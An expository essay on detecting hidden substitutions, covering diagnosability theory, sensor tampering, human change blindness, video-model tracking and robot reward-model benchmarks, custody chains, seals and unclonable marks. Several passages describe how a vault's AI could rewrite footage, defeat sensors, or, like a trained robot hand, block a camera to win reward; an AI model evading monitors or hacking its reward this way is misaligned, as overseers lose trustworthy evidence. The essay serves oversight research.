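A hidden event f is *diagnosable* if there is some number n such that, once f has occurred and at least n more events have followed, every run consistent with the readings contains f. Let s be a run that ends with f, and t a continuation of at least n events. The condition is that for every possible run ω,

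$$P(\omega) = P(st) \;\Rightarrow\; f \in \omega$$

An event f is not diagnosable if a run containing it can continue forever with the same observable events as a run without it.

Suppose the vault's door opens and closes again and again, and a thief can swap the stone once, while the door is open. What the owner can learn depends on the sensors:

| Sensors | Readings without a swap | Readings with a swap | Is the swap diagnosable? |
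|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Door sensor | Open, close | Open, close | No |
| Door sensor and scale; nobody else lifts the stone | Open, close | Open, lift, close | Yes |
| Door sensor and scale; staff sometimes lift the stone to clean it | Open, close, or open, lift, close | Open, lift, close | No |

The door sensor is still useful, because a door that stayed shut rules out a swap. Once the door has opened, the readings are consistent with both a swap and no swap, and further openings don't help. A scale under the stone can settle the question if every swap involves lifting the stone and nothing else does. If staff also lift the stone to clean it, the scale gives the same reading for a cleaning as for a swap, and the owner again can't tell which happened.

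The definition of diagnosability allows a delay. Suppose the scale stores the lift and transmits it only when the door next opens. The run with a swap then gives "open, close, open, lift", so the owner learns of the swap three events after it happened. For diagnosability, a stored reading is as good as a live one if it arrives within a fixed number of events and nobody can alter it.

Sampath and colleagues also showed how to test the condition. Their *diagnoser* uses a model of the system to track every possibility that fits the readings, and labels each one by whether the hidden event has occurred. With only a door sensor, the first "open" reading leaves two possibilities, that the stone on the pedestal is the original or that it is a substitute, and no later reading rules out either. With the scale, a "lift" reading leaves only the substitute, provided that staff never lift the stone.

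A faster test, from the early 2000s, runs two copies of the model side by side, one with a swap and one without, and requires their observable events to match. If the only sensor is on the door, the doors in the two copies can open and close together forever, which proves that the swap is not diagnosable.

Later observations can also help establish what state a system was in earlier. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, calls this a delayed estimate and computes it by ruling out any earlier state that could not have led to the later readings. If the original diamond turns up at an auction a year later, the owner can conclude that the stone on the pedestal was already a substitute last winter. But nothing guarantees that the diamond will turn up, so the swap is still not diagnosable.

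A thief would want the vault to have the opposite property, *opacity*. In *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, Yin (2026) defines a system as opaque if an outside observer can never be certain that it is, was or will be in a secret state. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a stronger condition than a lack of diagnosability. A swap is undiagnosable if at least one way of carrying it out is never detected, whereas opacity would require every way to go undetected. A thief who can choose the method needs only one undetectable way, as does an AI system that searches through many plans.

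### Whether access to the process is enough

Diagnosability guarantees detection only for the runs in the model. If the thief comes through the ceiling, the door sensor registers nothing. If the thief slides a fake of equal weight onto the scale while sliding the diamond off, the scale may not register a lift. Gaps in time can also hide a swap, so how often a tracker must look depends on how quickly somebody could make one. In each case the evaluator has access to the process but gets the same readings as if nothing had happened.

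An evaluator may also receive false data. Engineers in the 1990s modeled a possible sensor failure as another hidden event, and an owner can model tampering the same way. For example, "jam" can be a hidden event that stops the scale from working. The run "open, jam, swap, close" then gives only the readings "open, close", so the evaluator can no longer diagnose a swap that was diagnosable with a working scale.

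A sensor that fails only occasionally can have the same effect on the strict definition. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) covers sensors that can give different readings for the same event, but it still requires every run that could have produced the readings to contain the fault. A scale that misses one lift in a hundred fails this requirement because the missed lift might be the swap. The scale would still give the owner strong evidence most of the time, which a practical evaluator might accept.

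Sometimes another reading can show whether a sensor has failed or the world has changed. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) give the example of an odd pressure reading in a factory, which could come from a broken gauge or a real change in pressure. A real change usually also affects whatever depends on the pressure, whereas a broken gauge affects only its own reading. If nothing else depends on the pressure and the two causes produce similar readings, the data can't distinguish them.

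In the vault, a light detector behind the diamond could help check the scale. If the scale registers a lift but the light doesn't change, the scale has probably failed. If both change, somebody has probably moved the stone. Suhr and colleagues prefer explanations with fewer failures because they assume that failures are rare and independent of one another. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out gauges, but a thief who tampers with both the scale and the light detector breaks it, and the method would then favour the wrong explanation.

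### The regress of sensors

An owner who worries about the scale can point a camera at it, but that camera would need watching too, and so would any camera added to watch it.

The regress arises because a reading is evidence about the past only if the instrument was working beforehand. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes the record of an electron passing through a slit as a relation between a detector's "ready" state before the electron arrived and its "click" state afterwards. Someone who finds the detector in its click state can infer that an electron passed through only by assuming that the detector was ready earlier. The paper extends this requirement to evidence about the early universe, where trusting the data requires an assumption about how the universe began.

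An owner can end the series of checks early by inspecting the scale by hand on the day it is installed. The remaining assumption is then that nobody has altered it since. Sensors can also check one another, which avoids an endless series. If two cameras film each other, a thief who tampers with one appears on the other's recording, so the thief has to defeat both at once.

How much multiple sensors help depends on what they have in common. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing during a theft, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If all three send their data through a computer that the thief controls, it is the chance that the thief falsifies the data on that computer. The SmartVault's AI system operates the whole building, so one sensor that it can't reach may help more than many that it can. Sending readings out of the building as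 they occur also helps, because the system can't later change a copy stored elsewhere.

None of this answers Christiano and colleagues' worst case, in which a plan deceives every sensor at once.

### What the evaluator's information must depend on

An evaluator therefore needs a channel whose reading depends on which history occurred. Let H₀ be the set of histories in which the original stays, H₁ the set in which somebody swaps it, and O(h) everything the evaluator has received about history h by the time it gives a verdict. To be certain in every case, it needs

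$$O(h_0) \ne O(h_1) \quad \text{for every } h_0 \in H_0 \text{ and } h_1 \in H_1$$

If the readings are noisy, the same condition applies to every reading that each history might produce. An evaluator that can accept some errors needs only some readings to be more likely under one history than the other, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of readings limits its accuracy.

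H₁ must include swaps in which somebody tampers with the channel, and H₀ must include cleaning, repairs and equipment failures. The condition doesn't depend on when the evaluator receives the reading. A camera that films the diamond all year fails the condition if the vault's AI system can rewrite the video before the owner watches it. A counter on the scale satisfies the condition even if nobody reads it until December, provided that every swap advances the counter, nothing else does, and nobody can turn it back.

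## How well people and learned evaluators follow an object they watch

An evaluator may watch a complete film of a swap and still miss it, so access to the process helps only if the evaluator can use what it receives. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people keep track of things they are watching, and AI researchers now test video models on some of the same tasks.

### Following identical objects by their paths

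Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested whether people can follow several things that look exactly alike. Seven students watched ten white crosses on a screen. Between one and five of these, the targets, flashed for ten seconds. The flashing then stopped, and all ten crosses moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key if that cross was a target.

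When a cross flashed, the students couldn't tell from the screen alone whether it was a target, because targets differed from the other crosses only in their history. Yet they missed only 9.3% of the flashes on targets, and wrongly pressed the key on 4.9% of trials. With five targets, they caught 85.6% of the flashes. The task was fair because Pylyshyn and Storm kept the crosses at least 0.75 degrees apart, a little less than the width of a finger at arm's length. If two crosses had merged and then separated, nobody could have told which was which.

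People might follow several moving targets by visiting them one at a time, remembering where each one was and picking the nearest cross when they come back a moment later. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to make this method fail. Eleven graduate students followed four targets among eight crosses, which changed speed and direction several times a second and always had a neighbour within 1.5 degrees. At the fastest speed of attention anyone had reported, the one-at-a-time method would have succeeded on less than 20% of trials, and on no more than about 40% under very generous assumptions. The students correctly identified 87% of the flashes on targets. Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that the visual system has a few mental pointers that stick to several moving objects at once. Their calculation assumes that attention sweeps across the space between targets. If it can instead jump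 from one to the next in a few hundredths of a second, the case for pointers is weaker.

Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that the number of objects people can follow depends on how fast the objects move. Earlier experiments had usually found a limit of about four, which many psychologists took to be fixed. Alvarez and Franconeri showed people 16 identical circles, marked some as targets, and let each person set the fastest speed at which they could follow all the targets for about five seconds. Each extra target lowered that speed, the second by 30%. People could follow up to eight slow circles, but only one at the highest speeds. Twelve people tested at the speeds they had chosen were right about 94% of the time, so they had judged their own limits well.

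Alvarez and Franconeri suggest that people divide a limited supply of attention among the targets they follow. With more targets, people mark each one's position more coarsely, until a neighbouring circle falls inside the marked area and they confuse it with the target.

A rater watching one diamond in an uncluttered room is well within these limits, and can say it is the same stone because it never left its place. The rater probably couldn't do this for each of six identical parcels on a fast conveyor belt, though slowing the video down or giving each rater one parcel should help. However, everyone in these experiments knew which objects to follow and expected a question about them, and raters often don't.

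### A different person after the door has passed

In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Simons and Levin (1998) replaced one person with another in the middle of a conversation. An experimenter with a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two more experimenters carried a door between him and the pedestrian, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. The first experimenter took hold of the back of the door and left with it, while the carrier he relieved stayed behind and kept asking for directions with an identical map. The first experimenter and his replacement wore different clothes, differed in height by about five centimetres and had clearly distinguishable voices.

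Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were talking to a different person. The others went on giving directions and were surprised when they were told. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%, but even 75% would be poor for a check on identity.

All seven who noticed were about the same age as the experimenters, while those who missed the change were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look at members of their own group as individuals and at others as examples of a type. They repeated the experiment with the same two experimenters dressed as construction workers and approached only students. Four of the 12 noticed. One who didn't said she had seen the man only as a construction worker. In an earlier experiment by the same two psychologists, a third of 40 viewers noticed when one actor replaced another in a short film, although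 the actor was the only person on screen.

The pedestrians had plenty of visual evidence that the experimenter had changed, unlike an evaluator who gets identical observations from the original and the substitute. Anyone who saw the two experimenters side by side could have told them apart. In *Change blindness*, a review of such experiments, Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude that people miss changes whenever something draws their attention away from the change itself, and that attending to the object may not be enough to prevent this.

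Psychologists disagree about whether pedestrians who miss the swap stored too little about the first experimenter, or stored enough but never compared it with the second. *Memory for centrally attended changing objects in an incidental real-world change detection paradigm* (2002) supports the first explanation. After similar swaps, people tried to pick the experimenters out of a set of photographs, and those who had noticed the change did better with both faces. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects in motion pictures* (2003) supports the second. Viewers who had missed a change in a film could still recognise the object better than chance in almost all conditions, and were as accurate as viewers who had seen it change. Both explanations may be right, but for different scenes.

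If people remember the first person but don't compare them with the second, asking a rater "is this the same person?" may be enough. If they remember too little about the first person, the rater also needs to see a picture from the start of the video beside one from the end. Showing both pictures seems safer because it works in either case.

The wording of the question also affects what people report. Three of the 12 students in the second experiment first said they had seen nothing unusual, then claimed to have noticed the swap when the experimenter asked about it directly. None of the three could accurately describe a difference between the two experimenters. A rating form should therefore ask what changed as well as whether anything did.

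Nobody had told the pedestrians to check who they were talking to, so the experiment doesn't show how well a careful inspector would do. The pedestrians were more like a rater who is scoring something else. Someone scoring how gently a care robot lifts a patient, for example, may not think to check whether it is still the same patient.

### Whether infants count by path or by features

The pedestrians saw someone with a map standing in front of them both before and after the door passed. They may have assumed it was one person because the place was the same, and paid little attention to the face. Experiments with infants suggest that people rely on an object's place and path before they learn to rely on its features.

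In 1986, Spelke and Kestenbaum showed four-month-old babies two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the left edge of the left screen and went back behind it. Then an identical object came out from the right edge of the right screen and went back. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two objects. When the experimenters removed the screens, the babies looked longer if only one object was there. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise.

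Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, first repeated this experiment with 24 babies of about ten months, using toy ducks and foam balls. Half of the babies saw the object cross the gap between the screens, to check that two screens alone did not make them expect two objects. Xu and Carey then removed the clue from the path by using a single screen. One object, such as a rabbit, came out on the left, and a quite different one, such as a cup, came out on the right. An adult concludes that there are two objects, because a rabbit can't become a cup. The researchers then took the screen away to show either both objects or only one.

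In five experiments, ten-month-olds inferred that there were two objects when the path of movement required two, but not when the only evidence was a difference in the objects' features. By 12 months, babies could use the features as well. Xu and Carey propose that babies begin with a general idea of a physical object, which they track by its path, and only later learn what stays the same in each kind of thing. This is harder to learn because it differs between kinds. For example, a plant can be bigger than it was last month and still be the same plant, while a bigger chair is a different one.

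Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, offer another explanation. They distinguish following a single event as it unfolds from comparing one event with a later one. Xu and Carey's babies had to compare what they had seen at the screen with what remained when the screen was gone. They may have noticed that the rabbit and the cup were different but failed to make this comparison, much as some adults seem to remember a face without comparing it.

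Adults use both kinds of evidence, and which one is decisive depends on what they are tracking. Xu and Carey use the philosopher Eli Hirsch's example of a machine crushing an old car. The path through space and time is unbroken, but at some point there is no longer a car, only a lump of metal. A rater therefore needs to know whether the question is about the car or the metal.

### A shell game for video models

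Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, gave video models a task like Pylyshyn and Storm's. Their test, VET-Bench, published in March 2026, has 100 computer-generated videos of about 12 seconds each. In 50, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, and five swaps follow, each between two cups. In the other 50, the Queen of Hearts turns face down among three cards, which are then swapped the same way. The model has to say whether the ball or queen ends up on the left, in the middle or on the right. No single frame shows the answer or a complete swap.

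None of the existing models that Liu and Lee tested did clearly better than guessing, which gives one right answer in three. Gemini-3-Pro scored 34% and Gemini-3-Flash 30%. With 100 videos, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points either way.

Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the 189 filmed cup games in an older collection, the Perception Test, largely by recognising the right cup rather than following it. Recognising the cup takes one good frame. Liu and Lee found that in many clips the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, and that some clips ended with somebody lifting the cups. After they filtered out these clues, 107 questions remained and the model's score fell to 36%. On the 65 clips with three identical cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

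When the models erred, some gave an answer with no reasoning, and others guessed after writing that somebody had shuffled the cups. The Gemini-3 models wrote logical lists of swaps, but the lists often included swaps that hadn't happened or involved the wrong cups. They sometimes invented swaps even in videos where the cups stayed still.

Most of the other models did very well when nothing moved, but a single swap lowered their scores sharply. Using only two objects didn't help, even though the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

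These scores are for models from early 2026. Newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### How often a tracker has to look

A video is a series of still pictures, and the gaps between them matter when objects look alike. Let d be the furthest that any object can move between two frames, and Δ the smallest distance between any two objects in a frame. Liu and Lee require that

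$$2d < \Delta$$

In each frame, the ball's cup must be within d of where it was in the previous frame. No other cup can be within d of that point, because the two cups would then be at most 2d apart, which is less than Δ, and no two cups are ever that close. By the same reasoning, two cups from the earlier frame can't both match one cup in the later frame. A tracker that repeats this match from frame to frame will never lose the ball.

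Suppose that cups never come closer than 10 cm and move at up to 50 cm per second. At r frames per second, a cup moves at most 50/r cm between frames, so the condition is

$$2 \times \frac{50}{r} < 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > 10$$

The camera needs to record more than 10 frames per second. At 12, a cup moves at most about 4.2 cm between frames, so even two cups moving toward each other cover less than the gap between them. At three frames per second, two neighbouring cups have just enough time between frames to swap places by circling each other. The two pictures would then be identical, so no evaluator could tell from them that anything had moved.

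A swap in VET-Bench takes two seconds, and Liu and Lee consider one frame per second enough to follow it. That rate looks marginal by their own condition, because a frame taken halfway through the swap can show both cups about equally far from both starting places. The models that sampled least often may therefore have lacked some of the evidence. Sparse sampling can't explain every failure, because a small model that Liu and Lee trained on videos at eight frames per second also stayed at chance.

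The condition protects only against confusion between objects that move as assumed. It can fail if a thief's hand moves faster than the assumed top speed, if there is a cut in the film, or if a coat blocks the lens. The thief can also bring in a substitute from outside the picture, put it where the diamond was and hide the diamond in the same movement. If the frames miss the exchange, the tracker finds one stone near the predicted position and continues the diamond's path with the fake. Its rule gives exactly one match at every step, so it has no basis for reporting doubt.

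### Why writing out the path helps

Longer games raise a theoretical difficulty because the final arrangement of the cups depends on every swap and the order of the swaps, so a tracker can't simply count how often each swap occurred. If the ball starts on the left, swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves it to the right, while the same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle.

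Liu and Lee prove that for five or more identical objects, deciding whether each object has returned to its starting place is *NC¹-complete*. NC¹ is a class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers grows slowly with the length of the input, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Theorists already knew that working out the combined effect of a long series of swaps among five things is NC¹-complete. Liu and Lee show how to turn any such series into a video in which two objects at a time move around each other, so anything that could answer the question for the video could also solve the swap problem.

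Video models are transformers, which have the same number of layers however long the video is. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve such a problem for videos of every length. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can take as many steps as the video requires.

The theorem doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench, which has three objects and five swaps. A fixed number of layers may be able to carry out shortcuts for so few objects, but a model may not learn them. Liu and Lee trained the small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup games using only the final answers, and after 60 passes through the videos it still did no better than guessing.

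Liu and Lee had more success with Molmo2, which its developers had trained to follow objects in video. Molmo2 can write down an object's position every half second when asked to track it, but when asked where the queen is at the end, it answers at once and is right about as often as chance. They trained it to write the positions first and then answer from the last one, using 300 made-up, text-only examples and three minutes on one processor. Its score on VET-Bench rose from near chance to 91%.

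Since the training included no video, Molmo2 must already have been able to follow the cups, and the training only taught it to use this ability when answering a question. The written positions serve as the memory it needs for a judgment that depends on earlier events. At each step the model has to find the cup near its last recorded position, which is much easier than judging all five swaps together. The Gemini-3 models also wrote down steps, but theirs were coarse ("left swaps with middle") and often wrong from the start, and writing down a swap can't correct it if the model misperceived it.

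In the failures that Liu and Lee examined, the tracker's recorded path suddenly jumps from one cup to another. If such a tracker were used as a judge, an outside check could flag any jump longer than d and so catch some wrong answers without access to the right ones. Real scenes would be harder than VET-Bench, where the objects stay clear of one another and never blur or pass behind anything.

### Reward models that watch robots

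VET-Bench measures only tracking. A reward model also has to decide whether the outcome was the one somebody wanted. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on this with a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt. The failures are real and happened while trained systems controlled the robots. Nineteen of the evaluators were reward models for robots, seven were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one was a model that chooses between fixed answers.

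Annotators recorded when each part of a task was achieved or lost. From these records, Liang and colleagues worked out whether the robot was closer to or further from its goal at each second, and compared the evaluators' scores with the result. Of the 17,381 changes, 1,702 were losses. Because gains are much more common, Liang and colleagues rely more on the *F1 score* than on accuracy. The F1 score is high only if an evaluator catches most changes of a given type and raises few false alarms. They calculate it separately for gains and losses and average the two. An evaluator that always reports progress gets about 0.47, and half of the specialised reward models they tested with one camera did worse.

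No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score, 0.37, when it received a whole video at once. Of the losses it reported, 74% were real, but it reported only 24% of those that occurred. When it received two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36% of losses, but two thirds of its reports were false. In one video, a robot that is putting books back knocks over the whole shelf. Five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted for this video lowered their scores, but two gave a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell.

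Most of the losses were failed attempts and dropped objects. Only 66, in seven attempts, involved losing something the robot had already achieved, which is the type most like a theft. Robometer, one of the specialised models, caught 55% of these, and RoboReward caught none. Yet RoboReward was among the best at picking out completed attempts by their final scores. An evaluator can therefore judge the end of a video well but be poor at noticing what went wrong along the way.

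Part of the trouble is that progress usually increases with time in training videos. Developers often check a reward model by testing whether its scores rise during a successful video. Liang and colleagues point out that a score based only on elapsed time would pass this check perfectly.

**Hidden views.** For 347 videos in which the camera showed too little to judge the task, another camera had filmed the same attempt well. This allows a fair comparison, since only the view differs. The poorer view lowered the average F1 score of 24 of the 26 evaluators that could take part. These are some of the results, with the general models receiving whole videos:

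| Evaluator | Good view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

The losses are modest for most evaluators, partly because most of the poor views still showed something useful and partly because several evaluators already performed poorly.

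**Extra cameras.** Other views can show what one camera misses, if the evaluator can combine them. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for neighbouring frames rose from 0.635 with the main camera to 0.727 with all three. This also beat a majority vote among its separate verdicts on the three views, so it was evidently combining them. Five specialised models with a separate input for each camera also improved, but Flora-Rewarder, which received all the views side by side in one picture, did not. When the four general models in this comparison received whole videos, voting worked better than viewing the cameras together. An owner who adds cameras to a vault should therefore check that the evaluator uses them.

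### Whether these benchmarks test substitution

RRM-Bench-1K does not test substitution, since nobody in its videos replaces an object with a lookalike and no evaluator has to say whether an object is the one from the start. In the nearest cases, a robot handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. These cases were the hardest to score second by second. When the robot put an object in the wrong place, general models that compared neighbouring frames noticed between 4% and 35% of the losses, and those that received whole videos noticed at most 6%. A wrong placement looks like success to an evaluator that doesn't check it against the instruction. The error is still visible, though, whereas a good substitute would leave no visible evidence.

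Liang and colleagues compare their benchmark with 12 others for robot reward models. The 12 measure things like progress, success and recovery from mistakes, and none has substitution as its stated target. VET-Bench comes close to testing substitution because its objects are indistinguishable, but they only trade places. The door experiment on people tests substitution better than any of these benchmarks for models.

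A direct test of models would need pairs of videos that begin and end with the same images. In one video, somebody would swap the object, and in the other, somebody would pick it up, clean it and put it back. The swap could be in full view, partly hidden or completely hidden. Evaluators should do well when the swap is in full view. When it is completely hidden, the right response is to say that the video doesn't show whether the object was swapped.

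### Reporting that the evidence is missing

None of the evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K could give that response. The specialised models always return a score, and the instructions required the general models to return one too. When the general models compared two frames, they had to answer "closer" or "further", even if the pictures were ambiguous. The result therefore concerns how people query these models, and doesn't show whether the models could recognise missing evidence if they were allowed to report it.

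Some of their behaviour suggests that they might. In 22 videos, the camera showed none of the task. When six of the seven general models had to choose between two answers, they reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases. When the same six scored whole videos and could repeat a score, their scores were nearly constant, and they reported progress in at most 7% of cases. The benchmark counted the constant scores as mistakes, because the robot was making progress out of view. Liang and colleagues recognise that this is unfair, and recommend scoring such videos separately, so that an unchanged score or an abstention counts as correct.

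Abstaining is different from giving a low or middle score. A score of 0.5 could mean that the robot has done half the job or that the evaluator cannot tell how much it has done. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence separately, lowering confidence when the view is poor, and letting the evaluator request a better view.

Whether an evaluator should abstain depends on the costs and the chance of a swap. Suppose that after an uninformative video there is a 10% chance that somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake. Accepting a fake would cost the owner 100, rejecting the real diamond would cost 5, and calling a jeweller costs 3. Accepting the stone then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and rejecting it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the owner should call the jeweller. If the chance of a swap were 1%, accepting the stone would cost 1 on average, which is less than the jeweller's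 fee.

If the evaluator's score also trains the system being judged, abstentions must be scored carefully. If an abstention earned a middling reward, the system would get more reward for covering the camera than for failing in plain view. OpenAI's simulated robot hand learned to block the camera's view of an object it wasn't holding, which suggests that training could easily produce this behavior. Treating every abstention as a failure removes the incentive but also penalizes the system for accidents, such as a person walking past the lens. A fairer rule is to give no reward until somebody has inspected the result, though that brings back the work of inspection.

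### Failures of perception, memory and evidence

People and video models seem to rely on different cues. The people in these experiments could follow an object's path even when its appearance didn't help, and some took a stranger for the same person because the scene appeared to continue. The video models of early 2026 depended heavily on appearance and failed when they had only the path. A perfect substitute looks the same as the original, so those models lose the cue they used best. People lose sight of the path, the cue they use best, if the swap happens during a brief interruption.

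You can often find out why an evaluator failed by changing one thing about the task. If slowing the film helps, the evaluator was failing to perceive or follow the movement. If a record of the earlier state helps, it was failing to remember or compare. If only a new camera helps, the evidence was missing from the film.

| Failure | Did the evidence reach the evaluator? | Likely cause | What helps |
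|---|---|---|---|
| People lose fast circles | Yes | Too little attention for each one | Fewer or slower objects |
| Pedestrians miss the new experimenter | Yes | Weak memory, or no comparison | Probably a direct question and an earlier picture |
| Gemini-3 models list the wrong swaps | Probably | Misperceived movement | Better tracking |
| Molmo2 guesses when it answers at once | Yes | No record of the path | Writing down positions |
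| Reward models miss a wrong placement | Usually | No check against the instruction | Probably a list of conditions to verify |
| Evaluators report progress they can't see | No | Missing view and a forced answer | Another camera, or permission to abstain |

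## Records, seals and marks that carry history forward

An owner who was away during a theft may still learn what happened from a record, which is a mark, seal, log or piece of testimony that somebody made to carry information about the past. A gemmologist can't choose which unintended traces a diamond carries, but people can design a record around the question they expect to ask, though a thief can study that design too.

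### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a series of handovers in which the giver and the receiver both sign for the object. When police seize a bag of powder, the officer signs for it, then a storeroom clerk, then a chemist. Nobody watches the bag the whole time, but each signer vouches for the period when they held it. Because identity is transitive, if their statements are true and the periods leave no gaps, the bag the chemist receives is the one the officer seized.

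Small risks add up too. Suppose a diamond goes through 12 handovers, each with a 1% chance of a break that nobody notices. If the breaks are independent, the chance that the chain is intact is

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

or about 89%. To get 99% from 12 handovers, the owner would have to cut the risk at each one to about one in 1,200. A break is only an opportunity, though. If thieves exploit one break in twenty, the chance of a swap is about 0.6%.

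The calculation fails if one person can cause several breaks. A clerk who keeps all the signatures, for example, could invent the entire chain. Even a perfect chain covers only the time since its first link, so it can't reveal whether somebody switched the powder before the officer arrived.

### Seals on nuclear material

Seals let a chain of custody continue through long stretches when nobody is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and in 2021 it verified more than 17,000 passive (unpowered) seals. Its traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a loop of wire that ends in a small metal case. The inspector threads the wire around whatever needs closing and snaps a copper cap onto the base. Months or years later, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to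 headquarters, where staff check the unique markings inside the cap and base.

An intact seal shows only that nobody opened that closure between the two visits, so somebody must have measured the contents before sealing the container. Inferring that the contents are unchanged also assumes that there is no other way in, so the inspector examines the container as well as the seal.

DSIAC, a US defence information service, says someone can defeat a seal by getting past it and repairing the damage, or by replacing it with a counterfeit. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories responded with a prototype made of materials that "bruise" when somebody tampers with them. Other designs use glass or ceramic because the fragments are hard to reassemble. Nuclear Engineering International describes the IAEA's newer seal, which has a unique pattern etched into aluminium and polycarbonate. Inspectors can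 check it on the spot with a handheld device, so they no longer have to rely on a cut seal being kept secure on its way to headquarters.

The Acronym Institute published a criticism of the older metal seal, which US laboratories had developed for domestic use and the IAEA had adopted with very minor changes. A seal that is good enough for domestic use may not be good enough for a treaty. In domestic use, the plant's owner worries about thieves and wants the seal to work. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one cheating, with years of private access to the container and a national laboratory in which to practise defeating the seal.

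### Marks that are hard to copy

In *Physical One-Way Functions* (2002), Pappu and three co-authors proposed marks that even their maker couldn't reproduce. They set tiny glass spheres at random in a small block of clear epoxy and shone a laser through it. The spheres scatter the light into a speckled pattern, which changes completely when the laser's angle changes slightly. Engineers call such an object a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

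The owner first enrols the block by shining the laser at it from many angles, called challenges, and storing the pattern each one produces. To check the block later, the owner repeats one of the challenges and compares the new pattern with the stored one. Each challenge can be used only once, because an eavesdropper could record the pattern and replay it. Two readings of the same block never match exactly. Pappu's group converted each pattern into 2,400 bits and found that repeat readings of one block differed in about a quarter of the bits, while readings of different blocks differed in about half, as they would by chance.

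A correct response is strong evidence that the enrolled block is present, provided that nobody can copy the block or predict its responses. Attackers have trained software to predict the responses of some PUFs on computer chips. The evidence also depends on the stored patterns being secure, because anyone who can edit them can enrol a substitute.

If the owner of a painting glues a block to its frame and a thief replaces the canvas but leaves the frame, the block responds exactly as before. It is better to use the object's own structure as the mark, as diamond companies do when they scan a stone's flaws, but the check still covers only the part scanned. If shipwrights had replaced every plank of Theseus's ship except a marked one, the mark would pass the check, but it would be evidence only about that plank.

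### Quantum money

Glass spheres are hard to copy because nobody can place them precisely enough. Around 1970 the physicist Stephen Wiesner thought of a banknote that nobody could copy with any tools, because of the no-cloning theorem. Each note has a serial number and a row of particles, and the bank prepares each particle at random in one of four states:

$$|0\rangle, \quad |1\rangle, \quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|0\rangle + |1\rangle), \quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)$$

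The bank keeps a secret list of the particles' states, so it can measure each one in a way that a genuine note always passes undamaged. A counterfeiter without the list doesn't know which measurements to make. The best possible attempt to turn one note into two valid ones succeeds with probability 3/4 per particle. For a note with 100 particles, the chance of success is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion.

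Aaronson and Christiano (2012), in *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, repaired a serious weakness in this scheme. If the bank hands back notes that fail, a counterfeiter can alter one particle at a time and learn the list from the bank's verdicts. Their version stays secure through unlimited checks. They also designed a note that anyone could check without the bank. (This is the Paul Christiano who later co-wrote the SmartVault report.) The bank secretly picks a set A containing 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, chosen so that adding any two members bit by bit, without carrying, gives another member. The note is an equal superposition of all of them:

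$$|A\rangle = \frac{1}{2^{n/4}} \sum_{x \in A} |x\rangle$$

A shopkeeper runs a public program that tests whether strings belong to A, then transforms the note and runs a second program that tests whether strings belong to a related set. Only the genuine state is certain to pass both tests. A counterfeiter who measures the note gets a single string from A and destroys the superposition.

This works only if the public programs don't reveal A. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) presents the proof that the scheme is secure when the programs are black boxes. Real programs have readable code, so Aaronson and Christiano proposed using random polynomials to hide A there. *Cryptanalysis of Three Quantum Money Schemes* (2022) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for the problem on which that version's security rested.

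A secure token of this kind would show that no second valid copy exists, which a scan of a diamond can't do. But it wouldn't show that the diamond is the original, because a thief might move the token to another stone. The token's particles might not be the original ones either, since quantum teleportation can transfer their state to new particles.

### Comparing a warhead with a template

Under a disarmament treaty, a host country might present a warhead for dismantling, and arms inspectors would have to confirm that it was real without learning its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives three requirements for an ideal method: it must clear every real warhead, raise an alarm at every hoax and reveal nothing else.

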